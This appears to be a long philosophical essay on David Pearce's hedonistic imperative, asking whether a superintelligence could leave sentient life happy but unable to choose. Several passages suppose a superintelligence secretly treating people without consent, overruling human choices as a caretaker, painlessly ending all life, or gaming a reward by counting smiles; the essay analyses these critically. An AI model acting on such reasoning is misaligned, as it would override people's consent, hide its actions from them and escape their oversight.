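# The hedonistic imperative and superintelligence: would an intelligence explosion make sentient life happy but unable to choose?

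## The proposal, the intelligence explosion and the meaning of choice

The hedonistic imperative is the claim that humanity ought to abolish suffering in all sentient life through biotechnology. David Pearce, a British philosopher, argued for it in a 1995 online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. In the current version on HedWeb, he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove the biological basis of physical and mental pain over the next thousand years or so. He expects our posthuman descendants to then live in a happiness more intense than any human brain can now reach. Pearce considers bringing this about both technically possible and a moral duty.

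A superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, might carry out such a plan much sooner, or it might carry out something that only resembles the plan. Critics fear a future in which everyone feels well and nobody decides anything, but several quite different arrangements fit that description.

### Mood, its zero point and its set-point

Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. An experience that is neither is at hedonic zero, which Pearce's July 2026 essay *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS* calls a "natural watershed", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. A person's mood also has a set-point, the level to which it tends to return after good or bad events. On HedWeb, Pearce describes lottery winners and newlyweds whose elation fades, and he blames feedback mechanisms in the nervous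 system, known as the hedonic treadmill. If he is right, better circumstances alone cannot make people lastingly happy, and the remedy is to raise the set-point. As evidence that a brain can work with a higher set-point, he cites the small group of people, called hyperthymic, who have very high set-points without being manic.

Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, put to Pearce the familiar objection that people need bad experiences to appreciate good ones. Pearce replied that human hedonic tone today runs, schematically, from -10 through 0 to +10, and asked us to imagine genetic engineers moving it to a range from +70 to +100. The worst moment of such a life would be far better than the best moment of an existing one. The new range would also span thirty points instead of twenty, so events could still make a being feel much better or much worse. Someone who touches a hot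 stove now might drop from +2 to -8, and her engineered descendant might drop from +90 to +72. Both would have a signal to pull the hand away. Pearce calls this design "information-sensitive gradients of bliss".

Nobody has measured mood in these units. TheMadFool, a member of an online philosophy forum, quotes Pearce giving one imagined civilisation a range of +20 to +30 and another a range of +90 to +100. Pearce also told Raal that life at +70 would be "orders of magnitude" richer than today's peaks, which does not fit a plain ratio, since 70 is only seven times 10. The scale does illustrate the idea that the average level of mood and its responsiveness to events are separate quantities, so an engineer could raise the average without flattening the response. Much of the proposal depends on whether the two are separable in a working brain, which is an empirical question.

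Pearce sorts the available means into genes, drugs and electrodes. The electrodes are for wireheading, which means producing reward or pleasure by stimulating the brain directly instead of through the events that normally cause it. He treats wireheading as one of many options and complains that people mistake it for the whole programme because it is the easiest to picture. He regards drugs as a stopgap and favours changing the genes that govern pain and mood, through embryo selection and editing in humans and gene drives in wild animals. Gene drives spread an engineered trait through a population even where natural selection would otherwise remove it.

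### Good's argument and the position in late 2026

Pearce's manifesto allows a thousand years for ending suffering. When Joy (2025) asked him in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an anniversary interview, whether AI had changed his forecast, he still expected suffering to last at least several more centuries. In July 2026 he wrote that AI could in principle bring his goals within reach later this century, but he remained pessimistic about how long the change would take in practice.

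The classic reason to expect such a drastic compression comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

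Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It needs a further premise, about how large each improvement is compared with the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that progress may fizzle where ideas become harder to find, or where a shortage of computing power, data or human judgement holds the process back. They look for the conditions of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress while human labour and training compute stay constant. In simplified form their condition is:

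return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input changes by one per cent. Existing estimates put the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The response of research effort to AI capability must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model scoring one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance, would have to raise research productivity by 15%.

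Developers do report that AI is taking on more of their research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an April 2026 estimate by Anthropic's staff that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, and a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain comes to only about 9% a point when spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet of early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8; 15% a point would have meant roughly a ninefold speed-up. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (October 2026) adds that growing AI participation in research does not by itself show that each cycle of improvement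 increases the capacity for the next.

Even a real acceleration might be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to come first in work that a computer can check in a closed loop, such as software and mathematics, and to be slower in messier fields. Rewriting the mood systems of living species looks like one of these, because some side effects might take a lifetime to appear. Software that manages people's affairs requires far less biology, so machines could be taking care of people well before anyone can engineer bliss.

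### What it takes to be able to choose

Philosophers use the word "autonomy" for governing one's own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) describes Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom*, in which autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

A widower who can no longer manage the stairs has to decide where to live. If an infection has left him too delirious to hold the alternatives in mind and compare them, he lacks the capacity to decide, even if several suitable flats are free and his family is honest with him. If his mind is clear and nobody is pressing him, but the town has only one flat without stairs, he lacks real options. If he is clear-headed and has five flats to pick from, but his son, who wants him next door, invents burglaries at the other four, he lacks independence.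 He may be perfectly content with where he ends up in all three cases, so contentment is poor evidence that someone has chosen.

A person can be autonomous in general and still lack self-control in one part of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, some of whom cannot control their smoking. It also distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which depends on whether the desires that move people are authentically their own. If a designer made a being want exactly what it was going to get, the being would be free in the ordinary sense, but its autonomy would still be open to doubt.

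Philosophers disagree about how many options are adequate for autonomy. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that the standard is more demanding than people commonly suppose. He also argues, against Raz, that some people need access to options that are immoral in some respect. If Wall is right, a benevolent system that removed every way of doing wrong could make some people less autonomous. Making agony biologically impossible would be different, since few people think they might want to choose it.

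Independence is the hardest of Raz's conditions to define. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes that theories requiring critical reflection to be free of manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning must then spell out these conditions. Parents who raise a child's set-point before birth shape the desires the child will later reflect on, but parents who leave the genes to chance also do so, though unintentionally. Independence can also fail when nobody interferes. A servant whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still subject to what political philosophers call domination, because his freedom lasts only as long as the master allows it.

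Most animals probably never meet Raz's conditions. A gene drive that spares a rabbit pain doesn't deprive it of a plan of life. The worry about lost choice therefore mainly concerns persons, human or posthuman, even though Pearce's proposal covers all sentient life.

### Four futures

| Future | How its inhabitants feel | Who makes the important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uniform bliss | As much pleasure as possible, at every moment | Nobody, once the arrangement is in place |
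| 2. Raised gradients | Always above hedonic zero, better or worse as events go | The beings themselves |
| 3. Good care | Today's emotional range, in comfortable circumstances | AI systems |
| 4. Assisted self-government | Today's emotional range | People, with AI's help |

Uniform bliss comes closest to what the critics fear. In this scenario, some agent, probably a machine, arranges matter or minds to produce as much pleasure as possible. Matter arranged this way is usually called utilitronium or hedonium. Pleasure that never varies cannot indicate that one action is better than another, so nothing would guide decisions unless another signal did so. It is doubtful that there would still be anyone who had lost the ability to choose, rather than only pleasant experience without an agent. Pearce told Raal that classical utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces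 the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, seems to require turning all matter into hedonium, a prospect he called apocalyptic.

Pearce advocates raised gradients, which the EA Forum's entry *David Pearce* contrasts with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss". Life would then be happy, and all of Raz's conditions could still hold as long as mood above +70 does not impair judgement. But people could keep the ability to choose without keeping their present preferences. Pearce told Joy that a higher set-point obliges nobody to change their values or relationships, then immediately called this a story for conservative audiences. By July 2026 he was describing such reassurances as "just verbiage". The superhappy might freely choose things that their ancestors would not recognise as worth having.

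Good care requires no changes to people's brains. AI systems run the economy, medicine and government, and perhaps decide each person's education and career. People start with the same mental abilities as before, though any they never use may weaken. They may have more small options, for example in food or entertainment, but they lose the large ones. They also have no independence, because the systems can overrule everyone, however gently they use that power. Pearce's account of the hedonic treadmill implies that comfort would not secure happiness, because people would drift back to their old set-points. People may therefore lose choice without gaining lasting happiness in return.

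Under assisted self-government, AI advises people but they keep the final say, so they can still choose. They also still suffer, though perhaps less because of better medicine. Other people can still threaten their independence. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change might temporarily give political elites much more power, which they could use to capture institutions. The difference between assisted self-government and good care is also a matter of degree, since an adviser whom nobody ever overrules is governing in practice.

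These futures can be combined. Beings with raised gradients of well-being could live under AI caretakers. They would be reliably happy but would not govern themselves, and the cause would be the caretakers rather than their mood.

Whether an intelligence explosion would make sentient life happy but unable to choose is really three questions. The first is whether any of these futures would come about, which depends on technology, economics and politics. The second is whether sentient beings would lose the ability to choose in that future, which depends partly on what choice is and partly on how brains and institutions behave. The third is whether that loss would be bad. A hedonist about well-being, who holds that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, can agree that uniform bliss abolishes choice and see no loss of well-being in that. A perfectionist,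 who holds that exercising reason and agency is good in itself, can object to good care even if every person under it is content. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, if experiments established that very happy people decide as well as anyone else, raised gradients would look safer for choice, but the experiments would not show whether a superintelligence would build raised gradients or uniform bliss.

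## What Pearce argues about happiness, superintelligence and compulsion

Pearce has defended the hedonistic imperative for three decades, mostly in essays, interviews and written replies to objections. He has always wanted beings to keep making decisions while living entirely above hedonic zero. But some of his claims about superintelligence and about what utilitarian ethics demands suggest that such beings might not keep making decisions.

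### Electrodes, drugs and genes

Pearce told Raal that reading about wireheading as a child first made him think that technology might end suffering. Wireheaded rats, which can stimulate their brains' reward system by pressing a lever, keep pressing it until they collapse from exhaustion, and the effect hardly fades with repetition. Pearce thinks human wireheading repels people partly because it seems to make a mockery of relationships and culture. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) argues that humanity as a whole won't take this route because people who discover heroin or self-stimulation lose the motive to raise children, so others outbreed them.

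Drugs leave more of ordinary life in place. On HedWeb, Pearce describes patients at an American tuberculosis sanatorium in the early 1950s who took the drug iproniazid. After a few weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed beforehand. He reports that they did not need increasing doses to stay that way, and takes this as a clue that medicine can raise mood lastingly. But the older drugs in iproniazid's class can be dangerous without a strict diet. The mu-opioid system, which he considers the brain's most important system for pleasure, is also the one most closely tied to addiction. Even with a perfect drug, parents would have to medicate every new child from birth.

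Genetic changes appeal to Pearce in large part because they pass to the next generation without further effort. He thinks that altering a handful of genes for pain and mood could greatly reduce misery, but he acknowledges that such genes can have several effects. Mice given extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning, learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who adds the same gene and then alters a second one to blunt the pain, and he notes that the complications would soon multiply. Controlled trials in animals as long-lived as humans would take decades.

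Genome reform also gives the person affected less say than the other routes do. An adult can refuse an electrode or stop taking a pill, but nobody consents to their own genome. Pearce answers on HedWeb that we would not deliberately pass on a chronic pain syndrome so that our children could be "free to choose" whether to have it. In 2012 he added that ordinary sexual reproduction is an uncontrolled genetic experiment too. These points are fair, but they justify sparing a child a disease more readily than choosing a child's whole temperament, and his plan involves both.

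### A superintelligence that feels

I. J. Good imagined an intelligence explosion among machines, but Pearce hopes for one among humans, who would edit their own genes, add neural implants and use conventional AI as a tool. Each improvement would make the next one easier. He calls the end point full-spectrum superintelligence. Such a being would have the mathematical and verbal reasoning that IQ tests measure. It would also have a unified mind and a self, understand other minds from the inside, tell what matters from what is trivial, and navigate states of consciousness that no human has had. Pearce thinks only the mathematical and verbal reasoning clearly improves as computers get faster.

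Pearce thinks digital computers cannot be conscious because they cannot solve the binding problem, which is how separate neurons produce one unified experience. When a red ball rolls past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, but the observer sees one moving ball. Some brain injuries break up this unity. A person with motion blindness may see a lion in one place and then in another without seeing it move. Pearce finds it mysterious that billions of separate neurons share a single experience, since 330 million Americans communicate without forming a national mind. He conjectures that neurons combine through quantum superposition, in which a physical system occupies several states at once, and that the design of a classical digital computer rules this out.

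Pearce acknowledges that this is a minority view. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that conditions in the brain destroy large-scale quantum states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, apparently far too quickly for them to do any useful computing. Pearce told Raal that the neuroscientist Christof Koch has recently taken up a version of the idea, and Pearce believes that experiments could refute it. Even if he is right about brains, his inference from brains to computers is weak. Binding may have a classical explanation that nobody has found yet, and evolution might have found only one of several ways to unify a mind.

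A machine may not need consciousness to be powerful, though. In 2012 Pearce suspected that insentient machines would be poor at modelling human minds and that humans would outwit them, but he advised agnosticism. In 2025 he told Raal that we don't need consciousness to explain how digital computers behave. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't require it to feel anything. Pearce accepts that someone might program such a machine to turn the world into utilitronium, or into "dolorium", the corresponding material for suffering, though the machine would have no insight into the difference.

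### From intelligence to universal happiness

Pearce expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to behave better, because he thinks that intelligence of this kind tends towards happiness for everyone. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Sentient beings mostly seek pleasure and avoid pain.
2. More intelligent beings pursue their goals more effectively, so they will get better at making themselves happy.
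3. A full-spectrum superintelligence grasps every being's first-person perspective and weighs them all impartially.
4. Anyone who fully grasps an agony feels moved to end it.
5. A full-spectrum superintelligence will therefore try to end suffering, and to spread happiness, wherever it can reach.

The first two steps alone would produce a world of clever egoists. Pearce acknowledges this, remarking that Genghis Khan wasn't trying to spread universal bliss. He relies on empathy to get from one's own happiness to everyone's. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people who see someone else cut herself may feel a stab of pain. Pearce thinks that a being who felt everyone's pain in this way would act to relieve it without first working out whether it ought to, just as a person pulls her own hand out of a fire.

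The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. His example is a superintelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the thesis against philosophers who expect such an intelligent machine to realise that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Dung replies that the machine may well realise this, and may even write excellent papers on ethics, but still not care. If it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to change its goal, because doing so would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

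Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted internalism or leaned towards it. If there are also moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to guarantee that it will act well. Dung thinks that this mistakes a claim about concepts for a prediction about behaviour. If a machine declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had never made a sincere moral judgement, but internalism would not have prevented the killing.

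Pearce's claim about agony has a similar weakness. He writes that any agent who supposes that your agony doesn't matter has not adequately represented your perspective. If indifference alone counts as proof of inadequate representation, step 4 is true by definition, which leaves open whether a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would ever meet that definition. However, Pearce can reply, as a moral internalist cannot, that the being he describes feels the pain, and pain moves those who feel it more reliably than moral opinions do. Dung's point about motives then applies earlier, when the being decides whether to acquire universal empathy at all. A machine that wants paperclips, or a general who wants to win a war, has good reason not to acquire it.

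Nor does a being's sharing others' pain determine how it would respond. A being that felt the terror of every hunted gazelle could protect the gazelles or numb itself. It would also feel the lion's satisfaction and need some way to weigh the two. Pearce includes impartial weighing in his idea of a full-spectrum superintelligence rather than deriving it from empathy. He also concedes that raising happiness further, once suffering has ended, is less urgent than ending suffering. At most, then, the argument shows that a perfectly empathetic being would end suffering, which it could do either by making the sufferers happy or by ensuring that no one existed who could suffer.

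Dung also argues from the way developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and can become very good at maximising almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in endless circles instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward, and whether systems trained by other methods have final goals at all. But Pearce does not disagree with him about digital machines, which Pearce thinks cannot know or care about anyone's feelings. Dung also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI without being independent in humans. So neither of them gives a reason to expect that the digital systems now under development will become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent.

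### Gradients or permanent maximum bliss

Even a benevolent superintelligence might leave people unable to choose, depending on the kind of happiness it aimed at. In 2012 Pearce wrote that uniform bliss, like uniform despair, is inconsistent with intelligent agency, but he thought gradients of bliss avoid this problem. He added that the superhappy could keep as many or as few of their existing preferences as they liked, and could still prefer Shakespeare to romantic novels.

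He also thinks that the right kind of happiness makes people more active. One of HedWeb's *Objections* is that humanity might get stuck in a state better than the present one but far from the best. Pearce replies that boosting dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, increases the range of activities people find rewarding, which makes a species less likely to get stuck. He grants that some risk remains, but adds that getting stuck in paradise is, in a sense, what some of us want.

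In reply to another objection on HedWeb, Pearce explains why he doesn't recommend permanent, maximum bliss. His reasons are mostly practical. Adjusting the scale of human mood is a smaller engineering task than replacing the system of motivation. Beings who were always equally happy would have fewer descendants than beings whose moods still guided them. Many people also dislike the idea of unvarying bliss and would more readily accept gradients of it. None of these reasons implies that a life with choices is better than one without them, and Pearce expects all three to weaken as technology advances.

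Pearce doubts that people who could set the range of their own moods would keep settling for the lower end, once software warned them of everything that a dip in mood used to signal. Someone who chose a range of +90 to +100 yesterday, for example, would remember today that the hours at +90 felt worse than the hours at +100. Competition between species would not stop people from giving up the lower states either, once practically immortal beings had filled every niche. Pearce speculates that "the cumulative outcome of our choices may be the transcendence of traditional decision-making", and he sees no guarantee that a rational superintelligence would tolerate any dips at all. In this reply, he calls gradients of bliss a "more practical stopgap". He expects agency to have a long future, but he thinks the question of what happens eventually is probably too difficult to answer yet.

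Raised gradients could therefore turn into uniform bliss through a series of free decisions. Each decision might satisfy all of Raz's conditions for autonomy, but nobody would be able to reverse the last one. This outcome depends on people choosing their moods purely by how the moods feel, and Pearce calls the theory that pleasure and pain explain all choice simplistic and full of anomalies. Somebody who wants to finish a difficult novel, or to notice when her daughter is unhappy, may keep a wider range of feeling for that reason. Competition is also a poor safeguard if a single superintelligence controls who reproduces, because it could preserve uniformly blissful beings indefinitely.

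### Compulsion

Number 28 in HedWeb's *Objections* is that Pearce contradicts himself. He expects biotechnology to end all suffering and promises that nobody will be forced to be happy, but according to the objection, some people will always choose to stay miserable. Pearce replies by separating his moral claim from his prediction. He calls for an end to involuntary suffering, and he expects voluntary suffering to disappear too, because future people will be no more likely to choose it than we are to choose major surgery without an anaesthetic.

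That would be enough if everyone eventually agreed. But some people may not, and Pearce admits that an ethic of absolute personal freedom is probably untenable, since even a devout libertarian will make a sick child swallow foul-tasting medicine. More damagingly, he admits that extraterrestrials or our own descendants might be so intelligent that they see us as we see toddlers and pets, and may conclude that we do not know our own interests. He says libertarians must presumably hold that such beings should let us go on hurting ourselves. He finds this hard to reconcile with utilitarianism, because a few unpleasant minutes of treatment seem trivial next to an eternity of bliss. His solution is that even a hint of compulsion distresses most people, so a utilitarian who used it would defeat her own purpose.

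This solution depends on people finding out about the compulsion, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that ten thousand people refuse treatment, and that each will suffer 1,000 units without it. Treating them by force would prevent 10 million units of suffering. If the news caused eight billion other people 0.01 units of anxiety each, it would add 80 million. A utilitarian should then leave the refusers alone, as Pearce says. Now suppose that a superintelligence treats them secretly, perhaps by adding something to the water. Nobody else hears about it, so the 80 million units never arise. The refusers may feel some distress if they notice the change in themselves, but the treatment can remove that too. By the same calculation, a utilitarian should now favour compulsion.

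Pearce could reply that people would worry in advance about a superintelligence that was willing to treat them without their consent. This reasonable worry is a strong argument for designing one that never does so. But the rule will hold only if it binds the superintelligence even when nobody would find out about a violation. A superintelligence that only minimised distress would have no reason of its own to obey such a rule, and it could remove the worry as it would any other distress. To protect choice reliably, its designers would have to give consent weight beyond the distress people feel when others ignore it, but Pearce's utilitarian defence of freedom doesn't provide that weight.

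Pearce comes close to the problem when he discusses population. Number 31 of HedWeb's *Objections* concerns people who keep having children naturally and so pass on the old genes for suffering. Pearce predicts that medicine will conquer ageing within a few centuries, and that people who no longer die will run out of room unless somebody strictly controls reproduction. He expects state control of births to cause widespread and profound distress if nothing else changes, but he writes that biotechnology could "curb the craving to have children". People would then lose both an important option and the wish for it, so the distress that was supposed to rule out compulsion would never appear. Pearce says that switching such desires on and off sounds like a dystopian nightmare, asks who would do the switching, and declines to say what the mechanisms would be.

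He also presents some legal and moral limits without calling them compulsion. His manifesto suggests that a future society may outlaw deliberately re-creating today's ordinary range of consciousness because it would be cruel. In 2012 he wrote that full-spectrum superintelligences might "optimise your matter and energy into a blissful smart angel", but could not wantonly hurt you. He did not say whether they would ask for consent before optimising someone. A person they left alone would still depend on their goodwill, like the servant with the kind master.

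### Animals

Pearce does not object to compelling animals. He says that animals, like young children and people with severe mental disabilities, don't know their own interests, and he gives the example of a vet who injects a struggling animal with anaesthetic before surgery. He told Raal that gene drives and AI-guided nanobots might be the best tools for managing the well-being, diet, reproduction and fertility of tens of thousands of species. Wildlife would then live permanently under the kind of good care described in the earlier scenario. Predators would presumably stop hunting, and no animal would decide how many young to have.

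His argument from distress explains why the two cases differ. A rabbit does not know what a gene drive is and cannot resent one, so no distress offsets the suffering that the gene drive prevents. People who care about autonomy can permit the gene drive too, because a rabbit has no plan of life to lose. But the two arguments have different implications for humans. If only distress matters, a person who never learns about the change has no more protection than the rabbit, whereas if people matter because they can form and revise plans, they keep their claim to be left alone however gently a superintelligence overrules them.

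The toddler comparison also leaves it unclear whether the ability to judge one's own interests is relative. Doctors know far more than most of their patients, but they may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Competence here is a threshold, and whether a patient meets it doesn't depend on how intelligent the doctor is. A superintelligence that applied this standard would judge mature adults competent, but not toddlers or pets, whereas nearly everyone would fail if it compared us with itself. Pearce never says which standard should apply. His statement that mature adults are different from animals suggests a threshold, but he then writes that superior beings might find us "comparatively" no less deficient than toddlers, which suggests a relative standard.

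### Utilitronium and the off-switch

Pearce's worry about classical utilitarianism is that its best outcome includes the extinction of intelligent life. If only the sum of pleasure minus pain counts, and pleasure in a billion years counts as much as pleasure today, then matter that produces no pleasure is wasted. A planet of contented people wastes nearly all of its matter, because most of it is rock and even the people spend much of their energy on digestion, balance and neutral thoughts. A superintelligence could increase the total by converting everything into utilitronium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and sending out machines to do the same elsewhere. Pearce calls the result a "utilitronium shockwave".

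Pearce distinguishes a utilitronium shockwave from wireheading. A wirehead or a heroin addict has no ambition to convert anyone else, whereas only an advanced civilisation acting on a plan could launch a shockwave. That civilisation would also need to know what utilitronium is, which nobody does. One large blissful mind might be worth more than trillions of tiny, momentary pleasures, or less, and the theory needs a way to compare them. If Pearce is right about binding, ordinary computers could not serve as utilitronium at all, even if their programs produced reports of pleasure. He suggested to Raal that classical utilitarians could accept a compromise, in which a civilisation living on gradients of bliss survives as a small bubble inside a vast expanse of hedonium. Total happiness would fall only slightly short of the maximum, and some beings would still make decisions.

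Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. He explained the difference to Raal with a genie who offers to make one person's pleasure grow faster than exponentially if another person's suffering grows exponentially. A classical utilitarian has to accept, because the pleasure eventually far outweighs the suffering. Pearce would refuse. He would also walk away from Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose delights depend on the torment of a single child. For a negative utilitarian, moral duty is complete once suffering has ended, so there is no obligation to replace happy people with something happier. In a world without suffering, negative utilitarianism is therefore much less of a threat to people's ability to choose than classical utilitarianism.

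Negative utilitarianism is more dangerous in a world that still contains suffering, because killing everyone painlessly would end suffering too. In an interview with Raal published in September 2025, Pearce said he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering. He also said that, in practice, he wants the law to enshrine the sanctity of life, on negative utilitarian grounds. When Raal said he would choose a world converted by a utilitronium shockwave over a world without life, Pearce answered "Me too", which is a surprising preference for someone whose theory gives priority to reducing suffering. He called the implications of negative utilitarianism counterintuitive but thought those of classical utilitarianism were at least as bad.

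The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues against negative utilitarianism by comparing two outcomes, in a case that the Center for Reducing Suffering reproduces in a reply to him. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, then in a population of more than a trillion the pinpricks add up to more suffering, so a negative utilitarian has to choose the torture. They can avoid this conclusion by denying that small pains add up to a great one, but then they are no longer minimising total suffering.

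Pearce discussed a related case in which a blissful civilisation called Raal could avoid a single pinprick only by painlessly ceasing to exist. He argued that Raal should accept the pinprick because the prospect of obliteration would distress its members far more than the pinprick would hurt, though he said that this reasoning needed more work. The argument does not help with Gustafsson's case, in which everyone lives equally long and nobody has obliteration to fear. Like his argument against compulsion, it also relies on people knowing what is coming. If a superintelligence could end all life painlessly and without warning, nobody would feel any distress beforehand, and Pearce's theory would give it no reason not to do so.

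## Welfarist views: what a superintelligence should aim at if only well-being matters

Pearce's utilitarianism gives consent no weight beyond the distress people feel when others ignore it. Other welfarists need not agree, because welfarism, the view that all that ultimately matters is how well lives go for those who live them, does not by itself favour pleasure. What it recommends depends on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, which excludes money, since money is good only for what it buys. Most philosophers sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for us, while desire theorists hold that what is good for us is getting what we want. According to objective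 list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

The widower in the earlier example, whose son invents burglaries to get him to move in next door, might like the flat, never learn of the lie, and live there contentedly until he dies. Welfarists disagree about whether the lie would make his life any worse. A superintelligence that managed everyone's affairs could put us all in his position.

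### Hedonism

An influential argument for hedonism starts from the premise that anything that makes your life better or worse must affect your experience. *Hedonism* (2015), a chapter in a Routledge handbook, imagines that your brother has moved to Australia and cannot be reached. In one day he enjoys a party, breaks his arm, hears that he is dying of cancer, and then learns that his doctors can cure it. If his fortunes were part of your well-being, your life would have repeatedly become better and worse that day without your noticing, which seems incredible. The chapter adds that the premise is so close to hedonism that it may persuade only people who are already hedonists.

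If hedonism is right, the lie did not harm the widower. A superintelligence guided by hedonism would produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and it would let people choose only where choosing made someone feel better. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) apply the hedonistic standard even to trivial choices. Brad Hooker had objected that nobody acts wrongly by picking the sorbet flavour she likes least. They reply that she does, though only slightly, because she brings less pleasure into the world and nobody else gains. They also suggest that people may be happier if they feel free to choose without criticism in some areas of life.

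For people as they are now, this may be a strong defence of choice. Most of us know our own tastes better than anyone else does, and we resent interference. But a superintelligence might know our tastes better than we do, and might give us the feeling of freedom without the options.

A superintelligence might also act in secret. Singer and de Lazari-Radek defend what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called esoteric morality, which allows someone to break a generally useful rule when nobody will find out. Hooker holds that right and wrong depend on the best public rules, a view that assumes people are of roughly similar intelligence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that differences between humans may already be large enough to justify occasional secrecy. A superintelligence would differ from humans far more, so their reasoning could also justify the secret treatment that Pearce's utilitarianism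 seems to permit.

Many people will take this as a reason to reject hedonism. Singer and de Lazari-Radek distrust most such intuitions, because evolution or culture would have produced them whether or not they were true. They make an exception for universal benevolence, since making sacrifices for strangers rarely spreads one's genes. A wish to run one's own affairs probably helped our ancestors, so a hedonist can distrust that too. But our liking for pleasure also helped them, and hedonists need to explain why we shouldn't also distrust the belief that pleasure is good.

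They also admit they do not know exactly what pleasure is. If it is a particular kind of feeling, some people may not want it, and it is then unclear why it is good for them. If it is whatever feeling a person wants for its own sake, desire seems to be what matters. They are also unsure whether pleasure and pain lie on a single scale, because there is evidence that the brain handles them in different places. A superintelligence told to maximise pleasure minus pain would need an exchange rate between them, and a small change in that rate could justify a very different world.

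Even with the rate settled, maximising pleasure might not produce happy lives. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that people who imagine a future full of pleasure usually picture friends, plans and works of art. It might take less computation to simulate a single moment on a loop, such as a man's girlfriend accepting his marriage proposal. The pleasure that takes the least computation might be that of a butterfly sipping nectar. Friendship could add a lot of computation. If a thousand simulated people all know one another, the computer has to maintain 999,000 impressions of other people, but it needs none if each person is simulated alone.

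A hedonist might reply that pleasure requires consciousness, which may require something like a life, with memories and plans. The essay answers that someone who would stop pursuing economic growth if it no longer made people better off doesn't ultimately value growth. Similarly, anyone who would reject the looped proposal even if it were possible already values something besides pleasure. Hedonists can still accept the loop, but then they can't recommend their future by describing happy people who make decisions.

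John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking pleasures by quality as well as by intensity and duration. If only intensity and duration count, an oyster that feels faint pleasure for long enough has a better life than a person who lives eighty good years. Mill could reply that the pleasures of thought and judgement are worth more than any amount of the oyster's pleasure. A superintelligence that accepted this would have a reason to keep people who think and judge. But critics have long objected that this is no longer hedonism, because if these pleasures are better for being noble, something other than pleasantness adds value.

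A machine could also fail by the hedonist's own standard. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a 2002 proposal by Hibbard to program superintelligences to maximise human happiness, and the objection that such a machine might measure its success by counting smiling faces, even if the people smiling were not happy. Solving this measurement problem would not answer people who think that real happiness is not enough.

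### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's thought experiment, published in 1974, is the best-known argument that happiness is not enough. A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. Once inside, you will not know that you are in it, and it never breaks down. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life. As an argument against hedonism, the thought experiment can run as follows:

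1. If hedonism is true, two lives that feel exactly alike are equally good for the people living them.
2. A life inside the machine could feel exactly like a life outside it.
3. The life outside would still be better for the person living it.
4. Therefore, hedonism is false.

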